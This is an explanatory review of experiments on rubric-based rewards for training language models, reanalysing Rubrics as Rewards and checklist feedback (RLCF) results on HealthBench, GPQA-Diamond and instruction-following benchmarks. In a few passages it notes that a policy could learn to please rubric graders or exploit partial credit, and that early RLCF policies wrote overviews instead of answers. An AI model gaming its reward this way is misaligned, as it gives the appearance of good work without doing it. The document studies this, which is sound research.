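# Evolving, per-question and generic rubrics as rewards for long-form answers: what the ablation experiments show

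## What is being compared, and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with the highest rewards. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests. A survey of a research field or a piece of health advice can't be checked this way, because many different answers to one question can be good, and an answer may be accurate but incomplete or badly sourced.

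Developers have tried several substitutes. One is a reward model, a network trained on human choices between pairs of answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that such models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to overfit surface features such as length and formatting. Another is to ask a language model for a single mark out of ten, without specifying what the mark should measure. A rubric replaces the single mark with a list of criteria, often weighted. A model checks the answer against each criterion, and the results are added up to give the reward, so an answer that meets only some of the criteria earns partial credit. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran experiments on where the criteria should come from: one list for all questions, a separate list for each question, or a list that changes during training.

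### From criteria to a reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, score an answer *y* to a question *x* as follows:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\,v_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and the verdict *v* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it does not. A negative weight marks a fault. Only positive weights enter the denominator, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a harmful one can score below zero. Other groups use similar formulas. Gunjal and colleagues allow only yes or no verdicts and phrase faults positively ("avoids misinformation"). *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes an unweighted average of yes or no verdicts.

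An invented example shows how much the choice of criteria can matter. A user asks, "I take warfarin and have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding. Answer A is clearly written and recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen with food, plus a doctor's visit if the headache lasts more than three days. Answer B warns about the bleeding risk and suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead, with no further advice.

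Suppose the rubric is generic, with four criteria of weight 1: the answer addresses the question directly, reads clearly, is factually accurate, and tells the user when to see a doctor. A grader who finds the dose correct but only partly catches the drug interaction might give answer A the verdicts 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 3.5/4, or 0.88. Answer B gets 1, 1, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.75, so A, the dangerous answer, scores higher. If the grader spots the interaction and gives A a zero for accuracy, the two still only tie at 0.75.

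A rubric specific to this question reverses the order. The table also includes answer C, which covers everything, and answer D, which gives only the warning.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises bleeding risk | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Names signs that need urgent care, such as a sudden severe headache | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
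| Recommends ibuprofen without caution | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | −2/7 = −0.29 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| **Advantage** | | −1.57 | +0.52 | +1.12 | −0.07 |

Per-question rubrics are attractive because whoever writes the criteria puts the necessary knowledge into them, so the grader doesn't need to know anything about warfarin to grade an answer about it. But comparing per-question rubrics with generic ones is difficult because the per-question rubrics are both more specific and better informed.

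### From rewards to training, and why a criterion can go silent

The last row of the table comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning method in all three of these projects. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and measures each against the others. Mei and colleagues give the usual formula, in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

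$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

In the example, the mean is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Answer D's advantage is slightly below zero, even though everything in the answer is right, because the other answers score a little higher on average. Real groups are often larger than four. Shao and colleagues sample eight answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues sample sixteen.

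If we add a fifth criterion with weight 3, "replies in the language of the question", which all four answers meet, the scores change to 0.10, 0.80, 1.00 and 0.60, but the advantages stay the same. The new criterion adds the same amount to every answer's numerator and increases every denominator equally. Subtracting the mean cancels the first change, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the second. A criterion that no answer meets also leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO learns only from criteria on which the sampled answers differ.

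This is the basic case for changing a rubric during training. As the policy improves, all its answers to the warfarin question may include the bleeding warning after a few hundred steps. The criterion with the largest positive weight then no longer separates them. Once every answer looks like C, all scores tie at 1.00 and the policy learns nothing more from the question, although the answers may still differ in ways a doctor would care about. In a static rubric, a criterion stops separating answers once they all meet it, and a criterion that no answer has met starts separating them only when some answer does. A rubric writer who reads the current answers can add criteria that separate them, including negative ones for unforeseen bad habits.

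A criterion that every answer now meets is still useful if it stays in the rubric, because it will lower the reward of any later answer that fails it. If the criterion requiring a bleeding warning is deleted, for example, the policy can stop giving the warning without losing reward. Shao and colleagues therefore keep a permanent set of criteria for each question and remove only those added later.

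### Kinds of rubric and the models involved

A *generic rubric* is one fixed list of criteria used for every question, like the four general criteria applied to answers A and B. A *static per-question rubric* is a list of criteria written for one question before training and never changed. An *evolving rubric* also belongs to one question, but its criteria are added and removed during training in response to the policy's current answers.

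Per-question rubrics also differ in the information given to the model that writes them. The model writes a *closed-book rubric* from memory alone and a *search-based rubric* after receiving retrieved documents. Gunjal and colleagues instead gave the model a reference answer to each question.

Every experiment has four roles. The *policy* is the model being trained. The *rubric writer*, a model or a person, produces the criteria. The *training grader* checks the policy's answers against those criteria to set the reward, and the *benchmark judge* scores the finished policy on a test set. In DR Tulu, the policy began as Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria during training, GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers, and the judge varied by benchmark. One model, or one company's family of models, can fill several roles, and GPT-4.1-mini is also the judge on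 one of DR Tulu's test sets.

### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four test sets, which differ in who wrote the criteria and in what a point on the scale means.

| Benchmark | Questions | Source of the criteria | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations | Physicians | Criterion verdicts; can be negative | gpt-4o-mini in *Rubrics as Rewards* |
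| ResearchQA | 3,700 in the test set, 75 fields | gpt-4.1-mini, partly from survey articles | Average coverage of the criteria | gpt-4.1-mini |
| SQAv2 | 100 in the test set, computer science | A model, from ten systems' answers | Average of four measures | Gemini 2.5 Flash, later a newer Gemini model |
| DRB | 100 report tasks, 22 fields | The judge model, under four fixed headings | Share relative to a reference report | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

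**HealthBench** is the only one of the four with criteria written by doctors. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed it and that it is organized into seven themes and five axes of evaluation. Some criteria describe harmful content, and answers that meet them lose points. Results from studies that use 1,000 conversations may not be comparable, because the set could be the official "Hard" subset, the 1,000 prompts that Gunjal and colleagues held out for their ablations, or the random sample that Shao and colleagues drew to save time.

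**ResearchQA** (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from survey articles in academic journals. For each question, gpt-4.1-mini wrote one batch of criteria using an answer distilled from the survey and another using the question alone, then merged and ranked the two. Each question keeps up to eight criteria, and about 61% of them come from the survey-informed batch. Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, rated a sample of the results. The judge marks each criterion from 0 ("not at all" covered) to 4 ("completely"), and the benchmark reports the average as a percentage. This score does not penalize padding, so the original protocol asks for answers of about 250 words. Studies of research agents often use an official subset of 776 questions.

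**SQAv2**, short for AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, tests literature synthesis with citations. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, took its 100 test questions from real queries to a scientific search tool. To get the criteria, they had a language model extract the key points from ten systems' answers to each question, cluster similar points, and label each point critical or valuable, with critical points counting double. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, name Claude Opus 4 as the model that pooled the points and describe the process as fully automated.

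The rubric supplies only a quarter of the SQAv2 score, which is the plain average of four measures:

- Rubric coverage is the weighted share of the key points that the answer contains.
- Answer precision is the share of paragraphs that bear directly on the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claim they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

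For the two citation measures, the judge looks for a supporting quotation from the source and gives half credit if only the title is available. A model that gains 20 points on each citation measure gains 10 points overall, even if its answers cover no more key points. Determining whether a new kind of rubric improved the content of answers therefore requires looking at the four parts separately. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that the institute replaced the judge, a deprecated model, with a newer one from the same family, and that the scores were comparable.

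**DRB**, or DeepResearch Bench, consists of 100 report-writing tasks from domain experts, half in English and half in Chinese. The experts wrote the tasks but not the criteria. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, fix four headings (comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability) and let the judge model write weighted criteria under each heading for each task. The judge then scores the report side by side with a reference report from Google's Gemini Deep Research, and the final score is

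$$S_{\text{final}}=\frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}}+S_{\text{reference}}}$$

On a scale of 100, a score of 50 means the report matches the reference. The formula compresses differences. If the reference scores 8 and the report 6, the result is 43, only seven points below parity even though the report's raw score is a quarter lower. Shao and colleagues departed from the original protocol by using the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge and taking an unweighted average of the four headings.

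Shao and colleagues describe the rubrics of all four benchmarks as "human-written or human-verified", but humans wrote only HealthBench's. For ResearchQA and SQAv2, experts checked the quality of criteria written by a model. For DRB, the human check was whether the scores agree with expert ratings. Three of the four benchmarks therefore measure how well an answer satisfies criteria from a language model, as do most of the training rewards. The average over the four, often reported as the main result, combines scales that have little in common. A four-point gain on SQAv2, perhaps entirely from citations, raises the average as much as a four-point gain on HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

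### What a clean ablation holds fixed

An ablation removes or swaps one part of a method and keeps the rest. To credit a difference in scores to the kind of rubric, an experimenter must give every arm, or training condition, the same starting model, training questions, number of steps and training grader, and test all arms with the same judge. Each of these can change the scores even when the rubric stays the same. A policy that has already learned from example answers to search and cite produces better answers for GRPO to reinforce. Training questions that resemble a benchmark raise the score on that benchmark, and a lenient grader gives higher rewards under the same criteria.

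Some of the variants that Mei and colleagues compare train for longer than others, although they describe the variants as differing only in the source of the rubric. Some use rubrics from GPT-5 or Gemini and train on 1,000 instances. In others, the policy writes its own rubrics over successive rounds, and each round starts from the previous round's checkpoint, so the third-round model has had 3,000 instances of training. That model therefore differs from the GPT-5 variant in both the rubric writer and the amount of training.

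The information available to the rubric writer is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because changing the kind of rubric usually changes what its writer sees. In DR Tulu, the writer of the initial rubric sees the question and the results of one search, while the writer of an evolving rubric reads the policy's sampled answers and the documents the policy found. If training with evolving rubrics gives higher scores, the reason may be that the criteria were updated as the policy changed, or that their writer had read more. A static rubric written once, from an equally large set of documents and sample answers, would separate the two explanations. Comparisons between generic and per-question rubrics have the same problem when the per-question writer works from a reference answer. A fair comparison would let the generic rubric's grader see the same reference.

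Even two runs with identical settings produce different results, because the policy samples its answers at random. A gap of a point or two between single runs therefore means little until someone has repeated each arm and measured how much the results vary.

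## Rubrics as Rewards: a fixed list against rubrics written for each question

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, ran one of the first direct comparisons between a generic rubric and static per-question rubrics. They posted *Rubrics as Rewards* in July 2025, revised it in October and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Some scores changed between versions, and the main results below come from the conference version.

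The policy started as the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Gunjal and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, separately for medicine and science. The medical set has 20,166 questions and the science set 20,625, all from public collections of reasoning problems. About half of the medical questions ask for a diagnosis. *ClinAlign* (2026), a later study of training on clinicians' preferences, describes the medical set as mainly exam-style question answering. HealthBench consists of conversations, so the medical policies were tested on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on.

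GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, wrote the science ones. For each question, the model received a reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so most must be close to the minimum length. The model also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). Both during training and on HealthBench, gpt-4o-mini graded the answers.

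### Two ways to turn criteria into one number

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a per-question rubric into a reward. *Explicit aggregation* is the usual weighted sum of separate yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion, divided by the total weight. Essential criteria have weight 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In *implicit aggregation*, the grader reads all the criteria and their labels together and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1.

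Take a question about which scan best detects a stone in the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. The instructions for the rubric writer use this topic as an example, with non-contrast helical CT as the right answer. Suppose the rubric has four criteria:

- The answer names non-contrast helical CT (essential, 1.0).
- It explains that this scan detects stones of varying size and composition (important, 0.7).
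- It states its conclusion clearly (optional, 0.3).
- It avoids recommending a plain X-ray instead (pitfall, 0.9).

An answer that confidently recommends ultrasound fails the first two criteria and meets the others, so its explicit reward is 1.2/2.9, or 0.41, even though it gets the question wrong. Under the instructions to the rubric writer, a response that lacks an essential item is invalid, but this formula deducts only about a third of the full reward for the omission. With implicit aggregation, the grader can rate the same answer 2 out of 10, but nobody can then trace how much each criterion contributed. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

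The pitfalls may have caused a further problem. Gunjal and colleagues describe phrasing them positively, so that an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. But their published instructions tell the rubric writer to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give it a negative weight. If any pitfalls kept that wording, explicit aggregation would have rewarded the policy for making the mistake. Pitfalls make up 13% of the medical criteria, which is enough to matter. A grader reading the whole labelled list at once would be less likely to reward those mistakes.

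### The fixed list against the per-question rubrics

The main experiment has five trained arms. "Likert" in two of their names refers to the 1-to-10 rating scale. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, scored here as the percentage of correct answers.

| Arm | What the grader receives besides question and answer | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | – | 7.7 | 31.7 |
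| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | – | 22.7 | 35.0 |
| RaR-Predefined | Four generic criteria | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Direct-Likert | Nothing | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Reference-Likert | The reference answer | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| RaR-Explicit | Per-question criteria, judged one by one | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| RaR-Implicit | Per-question criteria, judged together | 31.2 | 37.6 |

Comparing RaR-Predefined with RaR-Explicit comes closest to isolating the effect of the kind of rubric. RaR-Predefined uses a fixed list of four equally weighted criteria for every question: the answer should be factually correct, cover all essential parts of the question, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. RaR-Explicit uses rubrics written for each question. Both use explicit aggregation, the same starting model, the same questions and the same grader. Gunjal and colleagues report that RaR-Explicit scores 29.7 on HealthBench,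 compared with 12.5 for RaR-Predefined. They attribute the fixed list's failure to generic criteria missing what each question requires, and conclude that effective training needs rubrics written for each question.

That explanation doesn't fit the Direct-Likert arm. Its grader has no criteria, so it has no more information about what a particular question requires than a grader with the four generic criteria. The policy still reached 25.5. Of the 17.2-point gap between the fixed list and the per-question rubric, 13.0 points separate the fixed list from Direct-Likert, although neither reward has question-specific information. Only 4.2 points separate Direct-Likert from the per-question rubric. The fixed list also left the policy ten points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, so what the policy failed to learn goes well beyond the details of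 individual medical questions.

One possible reason the fixed list did so badly is that its reward is coarse, though this is a guess. Four equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts allow only five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Many of the sixteen sampled answers to a question will therefore tie, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. A rubric of seven or eight criteria with unequal weights separates answers much more finely.

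Another possible explanation is the conciseness criterion, which controls a quarter of the reward. A one-line answer to an exam question can be correct, complete, concise and useful, and so earn full marks in training. Such short answers would score lower on HealthBench, where an answer gains points for each of the physicians' positive criteria that it meets. Answer lengths and the share of tied groups would help to decide between these explanations. Under either one, the problem would be this particular list of four criteria, and a longer generic list, or one that doesn't reward brevity, might do much better. *Health-SCORE* (2026) found that shared criteria worked better than generated per-question rubrics on health questions.

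The two arms also differ in information, since only the per-question rubrics drew on the reference answer. Reference-Likert, whose grader has the reference answer but no rubric, gives some idea of how much this matters. It scored 28.9, only 0.8 points below RaR-Explicit and 2.3 below RaR-Implicit. Wolfe's overview of this research, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, also finds that rubrics gain only marginally over the reference-based grader in these runs. So most of the per-question rubrics' lead over the fixed list disappears when they are compared with a grader that has the same reference answer and just rates responses on a ten-point scale.

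In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over Direct-Likert. Direct-Likert uses no generic rubric, so this headline result does not compare a fixed list with rubrics written for each question. The best arm, RaR-Implicit, used criteria derived from a reference answer, while the Direct-Likert grader had neither criteria nor a reference. The figure therefore combines the effect of the rubric with that of the extra information from the reference answer.

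The headline gain also varies between versions of the paper. Gunjal and colleagues first reported 28%, calculated from scores of 24.9 and 31.9 on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The conference version reports "up to" 31%, but its overall scores, 25.5 and 31.2, amount to a gain of 22%. The "up to" may refer to one of HealthBench's five scoring axes.

### GPQA-Diamond: a test without a rubric

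GPQA-Diamond measures only whether the model chose the correct option, not the style or coverage of its response. A program reads the letter the model chose, and if it can't find one, GPT-4o checks whether the response gives the correct option. This avoids a possible problem with HealthBench, which has its own rubrics. Training on rubrics could teach a policy to please rubric graders, which would raise its HealthBench score whether or not its answers improved.

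The methods ranked in nearly the same order. RaR-Explicit answered 36.9% of the questions correctly and RaR-Predefined 31.7%, the same as the untrained base model. The test has 198 questions, so the 5.2-point gap is about ten questions. Direct-Likert, at 34.8%, again scored well above RaR-Predefined. RaR-Implicit beat Reference-Likert by 1.1 points, or about two questions, and RaR-Explicit beat Reference-Likert by less than one point.

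Gunjal and colleagues read these gains as evidence that skills learned from rubrics carry over to tests without them. The gains do show that the policy learned more than how to satisfy a rubric grader. But the science rubrics can contain the answers to the training questions. When a question calls for a clear conclusion, the rubric writer is asked to include an essential criterion stating the final answer, such as "The final answer is (B)". For such a question, training with the rubric, like training with Reference-Likert, is partly ordinary training against an answer key. The three arms whose rewards drew on a reference answer scored between 36.5% and 37.6%, and the two without one scored 31.7% and 34.8%. Access to the right answer explains this pattern at least as well as the form of the rubric does.

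Each accuracy is an average over ten test runs of the same trained model, with the answer options in a different order each time, and has a 95% confidence interval. The interval reflects how sensitive the model is to the order of the options, but not the random variation between training runs. A second policy trained with the same settings could therefore score well above or below 36.9%, even if the interval around that figure is narrow.

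### Separating the rubric from the reference answer

A second set of experiments comes closer to separating the rubric from the information in it. Gunjal and colleagues held out 1,000 HealthBench conversations as a test set, HealthBench-1k, and trained on about 3,500 of the rest. Training and test questions were therefore of the same kind. All the rubric arms used implicit aggregation, so their graders gave a rating from 1 to 10, just like the graders in the arms without a rubric. Four of the arms form a two-by-two table:

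| HealthBench-1k score | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No rubric** | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| **Per-question rubric** | 32.0 | 35.9 |

Adding a rubric raises the score by 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. Adding a reference answer raises it by 7.8 points without a rubric and 3.9 with one. On average, the rubric contributes 6.15 points and the reference answer 5.85, which add up to the 12.0-point gap between having neither (the worst score) and having both (the best). On this evidence, about half of the advantage of a well-informed per-question rubric over a bare rating comes from the reference answer.

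The contributions of the rubric and the reference answer overlap. Together they add 12.0 points, but they would add 15.9 if they were independent. This makes sense, because both describe what a good answer to the particular question should contain.

The table isn't quite a clean factorial design, because the arms use the reference answer at different stages. In the arm without a rubric, the grader compares each answer with the reference directly. In the arm with both a rubric and a reference, only the rubric writer sees the reference, so its content reaches the grader only through the criteria. No one tested an arm whose grader received both, which might have scored higher than 35.9.

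The closed-book rubrics could also have brought in outside information. Their writer was apparently o3-mini, which is perhaps more knowledgeable than the grader, gpt-4o-mini. If so, some of the 8.1 points could reflect medical knowledge passed from o3-mini to the grader. Another experiment provides evidence against this. When gpt-4o-mini wrote the closed-book rubrics itself, the policy scored 32.7, which is 8.8 points higher than when gpt-4o-mini simply rated the answers. With Qwen-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, as the writer, the policy scored 31.9. These results are the best evidence in *Rubrics as Rewards* for the value of rubrics themselves. Writing down what a question requires, and keeping to the same list for all sixteen answers, seems to help even if the writer has no knowledge that the grader lacks.

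The 8.1-point gain shows the effect of having a per-question rubric compared with having none. The HealthBench-1k experiments have no arm with a generic rubric, and a sensible fixed list might have produced much of the same gain. The 12.5 from the main experiment doesn't supply the missing comparison, because that policy was trained on exam-style questions and tested on all 5,000 conversations. Settling this would require two more arms on the HealthBench-1k split, one graded with a generic rubric alone and one graded with a generic rubric and the reference answer.

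Supervised fine-tuning on the experts' answers, which trains the model to imitate them, gave a score of only 20.4, lower than any of the reinforcement learning arms. Expert answers were evidently more useful for grading this policy than as examples for it to copy. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy using the criteria that HealthBench's physicians had written for the training conversations. It scored 34.8, slightly below the 35.9 from rubrics that o3-mini wrote with a reference answer, even though physicians also wrote the criteria in the test.

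Gunjal and colleagues also tested the graders without training any policy. They took about 3,000 HealthBench conversations with an ideal answer approved by clinicians, had OpenAI's o3 model write a slightly worse version of each answer, and measured how often graders of different sizes rated the original higher. Graders given a rubric written without a reference answer did better than graders given no rubric, and those given a rubric written from a reference answer did better still. Rubrics helped the smallest graders most.

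The advantage of the reference-based rubrics in this test may be partly circular. If the rubric writer worked from the same approved answer that the grader later had to prefer, the criteria listed the facts that o3 later removed or distorted. The gain from closed-book rubrics doesn't have this weakness and is consistent with the training results.

### Which of the differences are large enough to interpret

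The HealthBench-1k experiments by Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a closed-book rubric did about as well as a reference answer. They conclude that even the weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" Reference-Likert, but that variant, the closed-book rubric, scored 32.0 against 31.7, and they give no significance test for the difference. In their separate comparison of rubric writers, closed-book rubrics from Qwen-32B-Instruct led to a score of 31.1, below Reference-Likert. The result is still useful because a developer can generate closed-book rubrics for questions that no expert has answered.

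The HealthBench-1k scores have no error bars, but some settings appear in more than one experiment, which gives a rough idea of the noise. When o3-mini wrote rubrics from reference answers, the policy scored 35.9 in one table and 37.2 in another. With closed-book rubrics, it scored 32.0 and 32.4, assuming o3-mini wrote them both times. These are not true repeats, because the experiments may have differed in small ways, such as the exact number of training conversations. Still, if two runs of the same setting typically differ by about 1.3 points, the standard deviation of a single run is around 0.9.

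By that measure, the gains of 8.1 points from adding a rubric and 7.8 from adding a reference are far too large to be chance. The smaller effects of 4.2 and 3.9 points are about three times the typical difference between runs and are probably real, though a noise estimate from one pair of scores can easily be off by a factor of two. The 1.1-point difference between human-written and model-written rubrics is well within the noise, as is the 1.5-point lead of implicit over explicit aggregation on HealthBench if the main runs varied as much as these.

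The comparison of rubric writers shows how easily noise can look like a ranking. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on closed-book rubrics from six models:

| Rubric writer | HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7 |
| o3-mini | 32.4 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1 |

Rubrics as Rewards concludes that larger or more capable models generally write more effective rubrics. GPT-4o scores highest, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores higher than the 32-billion one, and five of the six scores lie within 1.6 points of each other. If all six rubric writers were equally good and the standard deviation of a run were 0.9, the best and worst scores would differ by about 2.3 points on average. The actual difference is 3.1. GPT-4o may well write better rubrics than the others, but repeated runs would be needed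 to show this.

Experiments on rubric design call for the same caution. Gunjal and colleagues varied the parts of the rubric, for instance by dropping the importance weights or the pitfalls, and the scores ranged from 34.9 to 38.8. They found that weights and pitfalls made little difference, and suggest that a model writing pitfalls in advance has trouble predicting the mistakes a policy will make. That is a plausible reason for letting the rubric writer read the policy's answers during training, as the makers of evolving rubrics do. But the 3.9-point gap between the best and worst designs is only three times the gap between the two scores for o3-mini's reference-based rubrics, and comparing the extremes of several runs exaggerates the difference.

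Finally, Gunjal and colleagues tried different graders in training. With gpt-4o-mini, the policy scored 27.9 with rubrics and 25.3 with direct ratings. With Qwen graders of 32, 14 and 7 billion parameters, rubrics led by 0.8, 0.1 and 4.7 points. They conclude that rubrics are consistently better at every grader size and help small graders especially. Only the 7-billion grader supports the second claim, since the 14-billion one gained almost nothing. With rubrics, the 7-billion grader also produced a better policy than the two larger Qwen graders, scoring 26.7 against 25.0 and 26.2. This is more likely to be random variation than an advantage of smaller graders.

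## Checklist feedback: per-instruction checklists against reward models and general judges

Gunjal and colleagues compared per-question criteria with a coarse list of four generic criteria and with a 1-to-10 rating that used no criteria. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (posted in July 2025 and later presented at NeurIPS), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues used everyday instructions to compare per-question criteria with judges that score on a fine scale using general criteria. They named their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), and its checklists are static per-question rubrics.

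### From an instruction to a preference pair

The instructions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. For each of 130,000 instructions, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions. An answer is meant to be acceptable only if it passes all of them. Viswanathan and colleagues tried two ways of writing the checklists. For a *direct* checklist, the 72B model sees only the instruction. For a *candidate-based* one, four smaller Qwen2.5 models first answer the instruction. The 72B model then reads their answers, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The main experiments use candidate-based checklists.

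In early runs, some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added the same item to every checklist, so the reward includes a small generic rubric. This item has weight 100 and covers whether the answer addresses the request without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone.

The same 72-billion-parameter model then grades each item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the training program averages the grades. If code can check a requirement exactly, such as a mandatory keyword, the model also writes a short verifier program that returns 0 or 100, and the training program averages that result with the model's grade for the item. The answer's score is the weighted average of all items.

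In one published example, the task is to translate a greeting into Spanish. The two items, equally weighted, check whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. The program gave a correct translation 100, and the model gave it 95.2. The program also gave 100 to a garbled mixture of languages, but the model gave it 0. If the program checked only the first item, the correct answer would score about 96 and the garbled one 25, leaving aside the fixed item. Without a checklist, the same model gave both answers 100.

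RLCF uses these scores to choose between answers, not as rewards in GRPO. The starting model writes two answers to each instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and mark the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

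Here *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability the policy assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The checklist scores don't appear in the formula, so a pair scored 96 and 25 counts the same as a pair scored 96 and 90.

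RLCF therefore tests how well a checklist picks the better of two answers. All the answers are generated before training, so the policy can't be rewarded for finding new ways to exploit the checklist, as it could be under GRPO. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a later on-policy version that uses the share of checklist items passed as the reward, and notes that such partial credit can reward incomplete answers.

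### The baselines

Viswanathan and colleagues compare RLCF with five other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildChat instructions. All but the first use DPO and differ in how they choose the preferred answer.

| Baseline | Source of the training signal | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (distilled) | Answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for the policy to imitate | No reward |
| Skywork | A reward model with 27 billion parameters | Learned reward model |
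| ArmoRM | A reward model with 8 billion parameters | Learned reward model |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rates four fixed qualities from 1 to 5 | Generic rubric |
| AI Judge | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gives 25 overall scores from 0 to 100 | Generic rubric |

UltraFeedback's four qualities are instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. AI Judge matches RLCF more closely because it uses the same model and a nearly identical prompt, but no checklist. The published prompt opens with three general questions about whether the answer satisfies the specific requests, stays on topic and suits the context.

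### Results on five benchmarks

Three of the benchmarks test whether answers follow stated constraints. IFEval has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction, such as restrictions on keywords or capital letters, and uses rules to check compliance, as the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes. InFoBench measures the share of an instruction's requirements that an answer meets. The FollowBench figure below is the hard satisfaction rate, which counts an answer only if it meets every constraint. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, use more natural requests and measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. Each also has a variant that corrects for style or length.

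| Training | IFEval (average) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | Style-controlled | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| SFT (distilled) | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
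| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 or 72.6 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| AI Judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

UltraFeedback has two possible FollowBench scores. The published average is 72.6, but the scores for the five difficulty levels average 70.1. Three of those five scores are identical to AI Judge's, which looks like a copying error.

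Viswanathan and colleagues report that training with checklist feedback (RLCF) improved the starting model by 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. These gains don't show how much better a checklist is than another reward. Compared with AI Judge, RLCF scores 5.0 points higher on FollowBench, 8.0 on InFoBench and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. These differences are larger than the gains over the starting model because training with AI Judge made the model score lower than it did before training on six of the seven measures.

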